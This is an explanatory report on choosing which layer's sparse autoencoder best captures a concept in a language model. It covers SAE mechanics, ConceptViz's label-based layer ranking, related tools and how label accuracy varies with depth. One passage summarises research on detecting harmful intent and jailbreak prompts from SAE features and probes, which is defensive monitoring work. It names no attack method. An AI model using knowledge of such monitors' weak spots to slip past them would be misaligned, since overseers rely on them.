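# Choosing the sparse autoencoder layer that best captures a concept in a language model

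## Layers, sparse autoencoders and three meanings of a match

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to break the model's internal activity into parts that people can recognise, called features. One feature may be active on mentions of plants, another on Python error messages. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and an SAE normally works on the activity of a single layer, so covering a model with 26 layers takes 26 SAEs. Google and several independent researchers have published such collections. Anyone who wants the features for a given concept has to choose a layer, and the choice depends on what it means for a layer to "capture" a concept.

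### How a token passes through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. In "the river bank", the token "bank" starts with the same vector as in "the savings bank", and attention can bring information from "river" into the vector at "bank". The feed-forward block, often called an MLP, then works on each token separately. It consists of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector of its own back to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026),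 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to a token's vector $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \text{Attention}(\mathbf{x}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{next}} = \mathbf{x}' + \text{FeedForward}(\mathbf{x}')$$

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

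Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it, so whatever one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and notes that any single block usually contributes only a small fraction of it. Neighbouring layers therefore hold similar vectors, and their SAEs tend to find some of the same things. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attempt to build one large autoencoder by pooling features from the SAEs of several layers ran into this overlap, with features from different layers standing for more or less the same concept. A user searching for a concept will likewise often find candidates in several layers and have to tell them apart.

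### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The field began by studying individual neurons. The standard reason for moving on, given by Anthropic (2023), is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers use SAEs to find directions in activation space instead, and an SAE can have many more directions than the activation vector has entries.

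An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{f}$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those strengths. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

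Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The function $\sigma$ keeps most strengths at zero. In Google's SAEs it is a JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty for every active feature:

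$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active features})$$

As a toy example, suppose the stream has only two entries and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, all biases are zero, and every feature has a threshold of 4.5. For the activation (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5. Only the 5 passes the threshold, so the strengths are (0, 0, 5), and the decoder reconstructs the activation perfectly from a single feature, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Without the threshold, all three features would fire and the decoder would return (6, 8), twice the original activation.

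Real SAEs do the same thing on a larger scale. *gemma-loupe*, a set of SAEs by rhizomatous for Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model, expands a stream of 1,536 numbers into 49,152 features and lets 100 of them be active on a token. In practice the reconstruction is never perfect, and the harmful-intent experiments described below show that what it loses can matter.

If the next layer of the toy model adds (2, −3) to the stream, the vector becomes (5, 1). The old encoder then computes 5, 1 and 3.8. The feature that fired before no longer fires, a different one fires with strength 5, and the decoder returns (5, 0), which misses part of the vector. An SAE learns its directions and thresholds from the activations at one place in the model, so they may not fit activations from anywhere else. Lieberum and colleagues found that the raw size of activations can also vary by several orders of magnitude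 between layers and sites, and they had to normalise it before they could use one set of training parameters for all of them.

An SAE can fail even on the same layer of another version of the same model. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, atawfeek applied SAEs from the base model to the instruction-tuned (chat) version and measured variance explained, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The score at layer 7 was about −1,008. Training on the chat model's activations raised it to 0.83. The low score does not mean the features were useless. McDougall and colleagues start their chat-model SAEs from the base-model ones and find that a short period of further training is enough, so the feature directions may carry over between versions better than the calibration does.

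The other reason for working one layer at a time is that it takes fewer computing resources. If features can help to rebuild several layers at once, the decoder needs weights for every pair of layers, and McDougall and colleagues point out that the number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of layers. A later section covers autoencoders of this kind. Even single-layer SAEs can require a lot of computing power and storage. For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400, used over a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Most earlier work on modern models had covered only one layer.

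### The choice a user faces

Gemma Scope includes an SAE with 16,384 features for the residual stream after each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, or about 426,000 features in total. A second set with 65,536 features per layer adds another 1.7 million. Each SAE comes in several versions that differ in how many features are active at once. Gemma Scope also has separate SAEs for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of the other widths only at layer 12. They trained the widest SAEs, with a million features each, at layers 5, 12 and 19, roughly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model.

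Google DeepMind released the successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features. Four layers in each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% depth, have a wider range of SAE sizes, up to a million features on the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The developers recommend these four layers for finding features connected to behavioural traits. The *Gemma Scope 2* model card recommends them for nearly everyone not doing full circuit analysis (tracing how features in one layer drive features in the next), and suggests widths of 64,000 or 256,000 features.

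This is sensible advice for keeping the search small, but it also settles most of the layer question in advance. Many users take one layer at the middle of the model or about three-quarters of the way through. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, the page for Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-4b* opens on layer 17, at half depth. The SAEs for Google's newer Gemma 4 models follow the same pattern. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 30 of the 31B model, and the page for Neuronpedia's *gemma-4-e4b* shows layer 21. Both layers are at the midpoint, since the models have 60 and 42 layers respectively, according to the model card of zeromodels' *gemma-4-31b*.

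Some evidence supports using the middle layer. In research notes that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts and got their most reliable results at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. But they tested one concept in one model, so the result is weak evidence for other concepts, such as French grammar or sarcasm.

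Users can compare layers of Gemma 4 for themselves. The E2B model has gemma-loupe, which covers all 35 layers, and the 31B model has the SAEs Kruger released for all 60 layers in *60 Layers of Interpretability*.

### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how useful SAEs are. Smith and colleagues announced in March 2025 that Google DeepMind's team was deprioritising basic research on SAEs, after simple classifiers had beaten them at detecting harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple baselines could match SAEs on several tasks where they had looked promising. DeepMind's team still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its announcement, and the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new SAE variant. A more radical challenge came from researchers who think the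 field gave up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic made similar arguments in November. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) disagreed, after measuring 23 open models and finding that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many active neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly intact. Using neurons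 instead of SAEs would still require choosing a layer, since every neuron sits in one. For now SAEs have the practical advantage of large public collections with searchable labels.

### How features get their labels

After training, an SAE's features are numbered directions without names, so a language model labels them. McDougall and colleagues show the labelling model passages on which a feature fires and passages on which it does not, and ask for a short explanation of the difference, which serves as the label. To score the label, they give it to a model with a shuffled list of passages and ask which ones make the feature fire. A label scores well if the model sorts the passages correctly. Labels for features that fire rarely tend to score somewhat better than labels for features that fire often.

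Smith and colleagues point out that an average over all features gives a rare feature the same weight as one that is constantly active, so a set of labels can score well even if many of the features active on an ordinary sentence are still hard to interpret. They report that when one types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, the features that activate do not seem to fit a crisp explanation perfectly.

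Labels can also be missing. Kruger had Claude and GPT-4o label features independently, but only 50 of the 43,008 in each layer. A search through those labels covers 3,000 of about 2.6 million features, so a layer where it finds nothing may well contain the right feature without a label.

### Three meanings of a match

Suppose a user wants the layer of a model that best captures sarcasm. The claim that layer 14 does so could mean any of the following:

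- **The label matches the query.** Layer 14 has a feature whose label reads "sarcastic remarks" or something close to it. Label search finds such features by comparing the text of the query with the text of the labels, and the visual tool ConceptViz ranks layers on this basis.
- **The activations track the concept.** A feature at layer 14 is active on sarcastic passages and quiet on sincere ones. An example test measures this with texts of both kinds.
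- **Changing the feature changes the output.** Adding the feature's direction to the stream at layer 14 makes the model write sarcastically. Researchers call this steering.

The three kinds of match can easily point to different layers. In an invented example, layer 6 has a feature labelled "sarcastic remarks" because every passage given to the labelling model contained "yeah, right". The feature actually detects that phrase and misses most other sarcasm. Layer 14 has a feature that separates sarcastic from sincere passages very well, but its label is "negative product reviews" because reviews dominated its strongest examples. The feature that best makes the model sarcastic is at layer 18 and has a label about exclamation marks. Searching labels would lead to layer 6, testing on examples to layer 14, and steering to layer 18. Each of these mismatches has a cause that occurs in real models.

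A feature's label can differ from its activations because the label summarises only a handful of passages. It can be right about all of them while the feature stays inactive on most other instances of the concept. For example, when Smith and colleagues tried to recognise harmful requests from one SAE feature, even the best feature could not fit the training examples. Around 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, was nearly perfect on both when applied to the full activation vector. The same kind of probe did significantly worse on the new prompts when it had only the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. A low score in an example test can therefore mean either that the layer lacks the concept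 or that the layer has it and the SAE has failed to isolate it.

There is a different reason why a feature can track a concept well but have little influence on the output. The residual stream carries information forward, so a concept that the model works out at layer 10 may remain readable at layers 11 to 20 whether or not anything there uses it. An example test can then give all these layers similar scores. Steering, however, depends on the later layers, because a change at one layer can act only through those that follow. Near the end of the model, few layers remain, and the added direction mostly raises the probability of particular next tokens. Much earlier, many layers remain that can build on the change, transform it or cancel it. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer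 the model, though the team asks readers to treat this result as preliminary.

Labels usually describe what makes a feature fire, not what it does next. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description covers only when it activates and does not mention John, so searching the descriptions for that name would miss it.

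What a user measures often depends on which tools are available. For Gemma 3 4B, Neuronpedia lets visitors search the labels or run their own text through all layers. For Chanin's Gemma 4 SAE, it offers label search but has not enabled search by text. Steering takes the most work because the model has to generate new text for every feature and strength tested, and someone has to judge the results. Comparing a query with existing labels does not require running the language model, even across all 426,000 features of Gemma 2 2B.

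## Ranking layers by the text labels of their features

A label search returns a list of features, and the user still has to work out what the list implies about layers. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule for that step in *ConceptViz*, an interactive program that ranks a model's layers for a concept the user types in. The user then picks a layer and inspects and tests the features in its SAE. The ranking uses only the text of the labels, while the later steps use the model's activations.

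### How ConceptViz ranks layers

Li and colleagues used the 16,384-feature Gemma Scope SAE for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. They took the feature labels from Neuronpedia, where GPT-4o-mini had written each label from passages on which the feature fired strongly. Those passages came from a sample of 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, so a rare feature that fires on one token in a million would have only about five examples.

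ConceptViz compares a query with a label using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Li and colleagues chose OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers for each text. These vectors represent the wording of the query and the label, not the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

The ranking then takes five steps:

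1. Embed every label in advance, and embed the query when the user types it.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the query's vector $\mathbf{q}$ and each label's vector $\mathbf{e}$. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{e}}{\|\mathbf{q}\| \, \|\mathbf{e}\|}$$

3. Sort the features of all layers into one list by similarity, and take the 10, 100 and 1,000 nearest to the query.
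4. At each of these three cut-offs, count how many of the features belong to each layer, and rank the layers by that count.
5. Average each layer's three ranks.

Li and colleagues write the last step as follows, where $\text{SAE}_i$ is the SAE of layer $i$ and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of cut-offs:

$$\text{AvgRank}(\text{SAE}_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{K \in \mathcal{K}} \text{Rank}(\text{SAE}_i, \text{Top-}K), \qquad \mathcal{K} = \{10, 100, 1000\}$$

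The layer with the lowest average ranks first. For Gemma 2 2B, a query requires comparing one vector with about 426,000 others, which takes roughly 1.3 billion multiplications. An ordinary computer can do this in about a second.

Here is an invented example in which all the nearest features happen to lie in three layers:

| Layer | Among the 10 nearest | Among the 100 nearest | Among the 1,000 nearest | Ranks | Average rank |
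| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 35 | 330 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| 11 | 3 | 40 | 300 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 25 | 370 | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 |

Layer 4 has the best average rank, although it comes first at only one of the three cut-offs. The method uses several cut-offs because the 10 nearest labels should be specific matches, while the 1,000 nearest take in the wider subject around the concept. Li and colleagues argue that averaging the ranks keeps any single cut-off from determining the result.

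The outcome can still depend on very few features. If two of the ten nearest features belonged to layer 11 instead of layer 4, with the other columns unchanged, layer 11 would have five of the ten and layer 4 would have three. Their ranks at that cut-off would swap, and layer 11 would win with an average rank of 1.67 against 2.00. Labels near tenth place may differ very little in similarity, so slightly rewording two labels could change the recommended layer.

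### Problems with counting

The rule counts each layer's features within the cut-off and ignores how close each one is to the query. In an invented search for "sourdough baking" that keeps the ten nearest features, layer 14 has one, labelled "sourdough bread and starters", with a similarity of 0.82. Layer 6 has four, labelled "bread", "flour and dough", "fermentation" and "oven temperatures", with similarities between 0.55 and 0.60. The remaining five are in five other layers, one in each. At this cut-off, layer 6 ranks first, and layer 14, which has the only feature specifically about sourdough, ties for second with those five layers.

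Ranking layers by their single best label would put layer 14 first, but one wrong label could then decide the whole ranking. Counting many features guards against this. For the ten nearest features, it is easier to read the labels. This takes less than a minute, and a reader will notice "sourdough bread and starters" straight away.

The sourdough search also leaves 19 of the 26 layers with no feature among the ten nearest. Ten features can cover at most ten layers, so at least 16 layers will always tie with none. Li and colleagues give no rule for ranking tied layers, but the choice of rule can change which layer wins. For example, layer 20 might be one of the 19 layers with no feature but rank first at both larger cut-offs, while layer 6 ranks third and fourth.

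- If tied layers share a rank and the next group takes the next whole number, the empty layers all rank third. Layer 20 averages (3 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.67, layer 6 averages (1 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 2.67, and layer 20 wins.
- If tied layers each get the average of the places they occupy, the empty layers occupy places 8 to 26 and all get a rank of 17. Layer 20 then averages 6.33 and loses to layer 6.

A simple program might instead leave tied layers in their original order, which would rank layer 0 above layer 25 for a reason unrelated to the concept.

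Ties matter less at the cut-off of 1,000, but it is often unclear what the count measures. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B probably do not have 1,000 features about superheroes. If they have 40, the other 960 places go to labels that the embedding model puts nearby, such as those about comics, films and villains, and the layer with the most features on popular entertainment ranks first. For a broad query such as "negative emotions", many more of the 1,000 could be relevant. The rule gives this cut-off a third of the weight in both cases.

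A layer can also come first by luck. If the 1,000 nearest features were spread across the 26 layers at random, each layer would get 38 or 39 on average, but the highest count would typically be around 50 and the lowest around 27. A lead of that size is weak evidence that a layer is more related to the concept than the others. ConceptViz shows the scores at all three cut-offs beside each layer, so users can see when the lead is small. But it can't report that no layer matches, because there are always 1,000 nearest labels, even for a made-up word.

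Near-duplicate features can also distort the ranking. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that nothing in the training of an SAE limits how similar two features can be. They found five coffee features in a single SAE for Llama 3.1, whose activations did not separate in the way their labels suggested. For a query about coffee, that layer would get five points, while a layer with one good coffee feature would get one. Duplicates across layers can cause ties. Ten neighbouring layers could each have nearly the same sourdough feature with nearly the same label. All ten would then tie for first place at the smallest cut-off, and looser matches at the other two cut-offs would break the tie.

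Whether duplicates should count depends on the user's goal. Someone exploring how a model represents plants may prefer a layer with separate features for trees, crops and houseplants, and a high count is a reasonable sign of such a layer. The number of related features matters little to someone who wants a single feature to detect or steer a concept. ConceptViz is a tool for exploring, and its rule suits exploration better than detection or steering.

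The rule also works only if the layers have similar numbers of labels. Li and colleagues meet this condition because they use 16,384 features in every layer. In a mixed collection, a layer with 256,000 features would have about sixteen times as many chances to appear among the nearest 1,000 as one with 16,000. Having few labels also distorts the cut-offs. Kruger's SAEs for Gemma 4 31B have labels for only 3,000 features across 60 layers, so the nearest 1,000 would include a third of all the labels, most of them irrelevant to any given query.

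### Two searches: "plant" and "superhero"

ConceptViz has GPT-4o suggest better queries, which helps when a word has several meanings. Li and colleagues give the example of "interest", which could mean a hobby, a bank charge or someone's attention. They demonstrate the program with two searches by people they describe as domain experts. In the first, the user typed "plant" and GPT-4o suggested "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The user adopted the suggestion after seeing that more labels were highly similar to it than to the original query.

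A query that produces more high similarities is not necessarily better, though. A longer phrase written in the style of a label may score higher against labels in general. The suggested query also begins with "words related to", which describes a set of words more than a kind of living thing. If labels for low-level features tend to use similar phrasing, the new query would favour layers where such features are common. Li and colleagues do not report which layer the original query would have recommended, so it is unclear whether rewriting the query changed the recommended layer.

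With the new query, the strongest matches were concentrated in the earlier layers, and the user chose layer 4. One of its features, number 983, was labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". ConceptViz can check such a label in several ways. One is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. This shows which tokens the feature would promote if its direction reached the output unchanged. ConceptViz's token statistics for feature 983 highlighted "plant", "plants" and "planted".

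Another check is a chart that ranks sample passages by how strongly the feature fires on them and by how similar they are to the feature's label. If the label is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. Feature 983 fired strongly on one passage that had little to do with botany but used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature responds mainly to the word "plant", though it is also associated with the botanical meaning.

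As a final check, the user steered the model while it continued a sentence about entering the world's most beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature added more plants and botanical vocabulary to the text, and suppressing it shifted the focus to the surroundings and the narrator's emotions. But a garden prompt already makes text about plants likely, and the model wrote about the garden even without steering. A prompt about industry would have been a better test, because the model could then have written about either factories or vegetation.

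The case shows that the program's checks can expose a misleading label. But they examine only features in the layer the user has already picked, so they cannot show that it was the right layer. A later layer, after attention has brought in more of the surrounding words, might have a feature that fires on vegetation and not on factories. Finding out would require repeating the checks in other layers, which Li and colleagues do not report doing.

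The second search was for "superhero", and the user chose layer 11, a little before the middle of the model. Feature 6610 in that layer is labeled "references to superhero characters and their narratives", and it fired strongly on superhero names. The user then steered with it after the words "My favorite hero is". High strengths produced names such as "Dr. Strange", while lower strengths produced more general references to characters.

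The user then asked for other features that fire on the tokens for names like Superman and Batman. ConceptViz returned three, including feature 12945, which fired on a wide range of unrelated text, and feature 9638, which responded to heroic films. Feature 9638 fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so the user concluded that it was specific to entertainment franchises, while feature 6610 captured heroes more generally. The user had found 9638 through its activations, not its label, which suggests that a label search can miss relevant features even within the chosen layer.

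This search also includes no comparison with other layers. Feature 6610 may well be a good superhero feature, but layers 10 and 12 could have equally good ones. The two searches show that a user can find a plausible feature by starting from the ranking, but not how much worse the user would have done by always starting from the middle layer.

### The user study

Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 participants, all undergraduate or master's students in computer science who had taken part in research on language models. Three had experience with explainability research. Each session lasted 80 minutes. After 20 minutes of training, the participants had 20 minutes to find the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions", then 20 minutes to explore a subject of their own choice, such as food or history. They spent the rest of the session on a questionnaire and an interview.

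On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average of 4.58 to the statement that the layer view helped them find the most relevant SAEs. Seven gave it a 5 and five gave it a 4. One said that it let them quickly identify the layer most relevant to their query. The program's other views scored between 4.42 and 4.58.

These ratings measure satisfaction. The study had no comparison group that used Neuronpedia or chose layers at random, and Li and colleagues do not report which layers participants picked for "negative emotions" or whether any two picked the same one. Without an independent measure of the right layer, participants could have noticed a misleading ranking only if the features looked obviously wrong. Seeing a layer ranked first may have been enough to make them feel that the tool had found the most relevant one.

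A more informative version of the study would give half of the participants the ranking and the other half the same program with the layers in a shuffled order. The researchers could then test how well the feature each participant chose distinguishes new texts with negative emotions from new texts without them. If the first group's features did no better, the ranking would add little beyond a place to start.

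One participant, P9, said that using the layer view well requires knowing how layers differ, and that "lower-level SAEs detect concrete patterns while higher-level ones capture abstract concepts". This is a common claim about depth, but here it is one student's interview comment rather than a finding of the study. Li and colleagues did not measure how concrete or abstract the features at each layer were, and the two searches don't settle whether the claim is true, since they cover one query each at two layers. Research that does bear on the claim is discussed later in this report.

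### Other tools for searching labels

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, the program most similar to ConceptViz, though it counts matches differently. It also covers the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, but uses the SAEs with about 65,000 features each. It takes a whole list of concepts at once. One list has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories such as mammals and food, and another has 1,683 academic subjects. For each concept and each layer, the program retrieves the features whose labels have a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept. A bar chart shows how many concepts it has found in each layer.

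A fixed threshold avoids one of the problems above, because a concept with no close labels will get no matches. But someone has to choose the threshold, and 0.5 may be strict for one query and lax for another. Yan and colleagues let users adjust the threshold.

In their results, the ambiguous query "fox" consistently retrieved features related to Fox News across layers, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbouring concept. Someone interested in the animal who looked only at the counts would therefore rank layers by their number of features for the television channel. Rewriting the query, as ConceptViz suggests, might help, and reading the labels certainly would. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the quality of the automatic labels, and they don't report comparing the counts with activations.

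Neuronpedia's label search does not rank layers. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, describes it as a search over all the labels on the site, separate from the function that runs a user's text through a model. The site has more than 50 million features and other vectors. A user can search all of them or only those in a release, a model or particular SAEs, as the page for Neuronpedia's *Temporal Feature Analysis* shows. Every SAE's name includes its layer, so a user can see which layer each result comes from, but has to count the results for each layer by hand. For example, GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, in Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* guide, is the SAE for layer 9 of GPT-2 Small.

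Neuronpedia matches searches to labels in much the same way as ConceptViz. According to a copy of Neuronpedia's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the site uses the same embedding model but with 256 numbers per text instead of 3,072. A search for "cat" will also find labels such as "feline", "tabby" and "animal". At four bytes per number, 50 million labels would take up about 614 gigabytes at full length and 51 gigabytes at the shorter one. The shorter vectors also hold less detail, so the two programs could rank the same labels differently, and features near a cut-off would be the most likely to be included by one program and left out by the other.

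For finding one feature, a plain list of matches has an advantage over a ranking of layers. The exact match for sourdough would appear at the top with its layer beside it, and four loose matches in layer 6 would not push it down. When dozens of features match about equally well, the list is less useful and a count by layer starts to be informative.

A language model could also filter the list before anyone counts it. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a model this way to identify the features that are likely to appear in a text that fits a query. The paper does this to find documents, not to choose a layer, but the same step could remove features about Fox News from a search for foxes. It would not correct wrong labels, because the filtering model is given only the labels.

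Some tools use label embeddings but leave the choice of layer to the user. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which arranges the feature labels of one SAE on a zoomable map, from broad groups down to individual features. The paper demonstrates it on 36,864 features from layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5-mini wrote each label from the 16 passages on which the feature fired most strongly.

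Marcílio-Jr and Eler want to help users find things they would not have thought to search for. For instance, when they zoomed in on a group of punctuation features, they came across some that specialise in dashes and in the markers between list items. Their map covers only layer 27, so it cannot show whether that layer was a good place to look. One could build a map for every layer and compare them by eye, but one would first have to label every layer's features.

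The labels in Concept Explorer are also much longer than those in the ConceptViz examples, and some list many sample tokens over several lines. A long label like this may have a different similarity to a one-word query than a short label for the same feature. A ranking of layers is therefore most reliable when the same model has labelled every layer with the same instructions. Labels on Neuronpedia may not meet this condition, because users can create new ones with a choice of models. Lin lists several from OpenAI and Anthropic.

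### Do label rankings agree with activations?

Ranking layers by labels assumes that a layer with many matching labels also has features that track the concept well. There is no known published test of this assumption. Li and colleagues check individual features after choosing a layer, and Yan and colleagues study how features relate to one another.

Researchers who select features by their activations tend to take the layer as given. *MAxBench* (2026) scores every feature in an SAE by how well it separates texts with a concept from texts without it and keeps the best 16, but it does this at a fixed layer for each model. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) searches for features in an image generator one layer at a time and states that he proposes no method for choosing between layers. For most of his experiments, he used the block of the network that had done best in preliminary trials.

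A direct test would not be difficult. One would take perhaps a hundred concepts, collect texts with and without each, and let $S(c, l)$ be the score of the best feature in layer $l$ at telling the two kinds of text apart for concept $c$. If the label ranking recommends layer $l^*$, the cost of following it is

$$\text{loss}(c) = \max_l S(c, l) - S(c, l^*)$$

The loss is the difference between the best layer's score and the recommended layer's score. If the best layer scores 0.92 and the recommended one 0.90, the loss is 0.02. Loss is a fairer measure than how often the ranking finds the exact best layer, because neighbouring layers often have similar features and the difference between first and third place may not matter. The natural comparison would be the loss from always using the middle layer. A ranking with no lower loss than that would not be worth computing, at least for people who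 want features that track a concept. Judging a ranking for steering would require a separate score based on the model's output.

Some agreement is plausible, because labels come from activations and a layer with no trace of a concept is unlikely to have many features labelled with it. But individual labels can be badly wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all, and it responded instead to a narrower subject, the programming language Dart.

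If errors like this were equally common in every layer, they would add noise to the counts, but a large enough lead would still be evidence in a layer's favour. The problem would be more serious if labels were more accurate in some layers than in others. A feature that fires on the word "plant" is easy to label, and its label will be close to the query "plant". A feature that fires on vegetation under many names may get a vaguer label that is further from the query, even if it tracks the concept better. The ranking would then favour layers whose features are easy to describe.

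## How reliable the labels are at different depths

Differences in label accuracy between layers could badly distort the counts behind ConceptViz's average-rank rule. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 75% for labels at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B and 36% at layer 11. Suppose each layer had 40 features about a concept, and those percentages of them were labelled correctly. A search would then find about 30 features at layer 3 and 14 at layer 11, so layer 3 would seem to have twice as many. Other researchers have found different patterns, partly because they score labels in different ways.

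### How researchers score a label

Simulation, a method from 2023, has a language model read a label and predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests that need less compute, in which a judge model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, which McDougall and colleagues also used for Gemma Scope 2, the judge decides whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones where the feature fires. Human ratings of labels correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

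Even the cheaper tests cost much more than the labelling. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs about $200, while scoring the labels by fuzzing costs about $6,800.

Generative accuracy starts from the label. A language model writes new sentences to fit it, and researchers count how many drive the feature above half of its highest known activation. This measure is the most relevant to searching by label, because someone who picks a feature by its label expects it to fire on texts that fit the label. *SAEExplainer* also uses a more lenient input score. A model writes five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the sentences that fit.

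All these tests concern what makes a feature fire. An output score instead tests whether the label describes what the feature makes the model write. *SAEExplainer* amplified a feature while the model continued short openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge then chose which of the three sets of continuations best fitted the label. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

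### Scores from early to late layers

*SAEExplainer* trains a language model to write labels from a feature's direction, using the activations that its labels produce as feedback. The researchers tested it on Gemma 2 9B at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% depth. Generative accuracy, input score and output score were all highest at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. In the later layers, the input score recovered to above 80%, but the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90% depth.

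The researchers also compared their labels with Neuronpedia's default ones, using 300 features per layer:

| Model and layer | Labels | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Neuronpedia | 21% | 63% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | SAEExplainer | 46% | 77% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Neuronpedia | 28% | 70% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | SAEExplainer | 55% | 84% | 72% |
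| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | Neuronpedia | 38% | 67% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | SAEExplainer | 54% | 83% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | Neuronpedia | 16% | 38% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | SAEExplainer | 27% | 51% | 38% |

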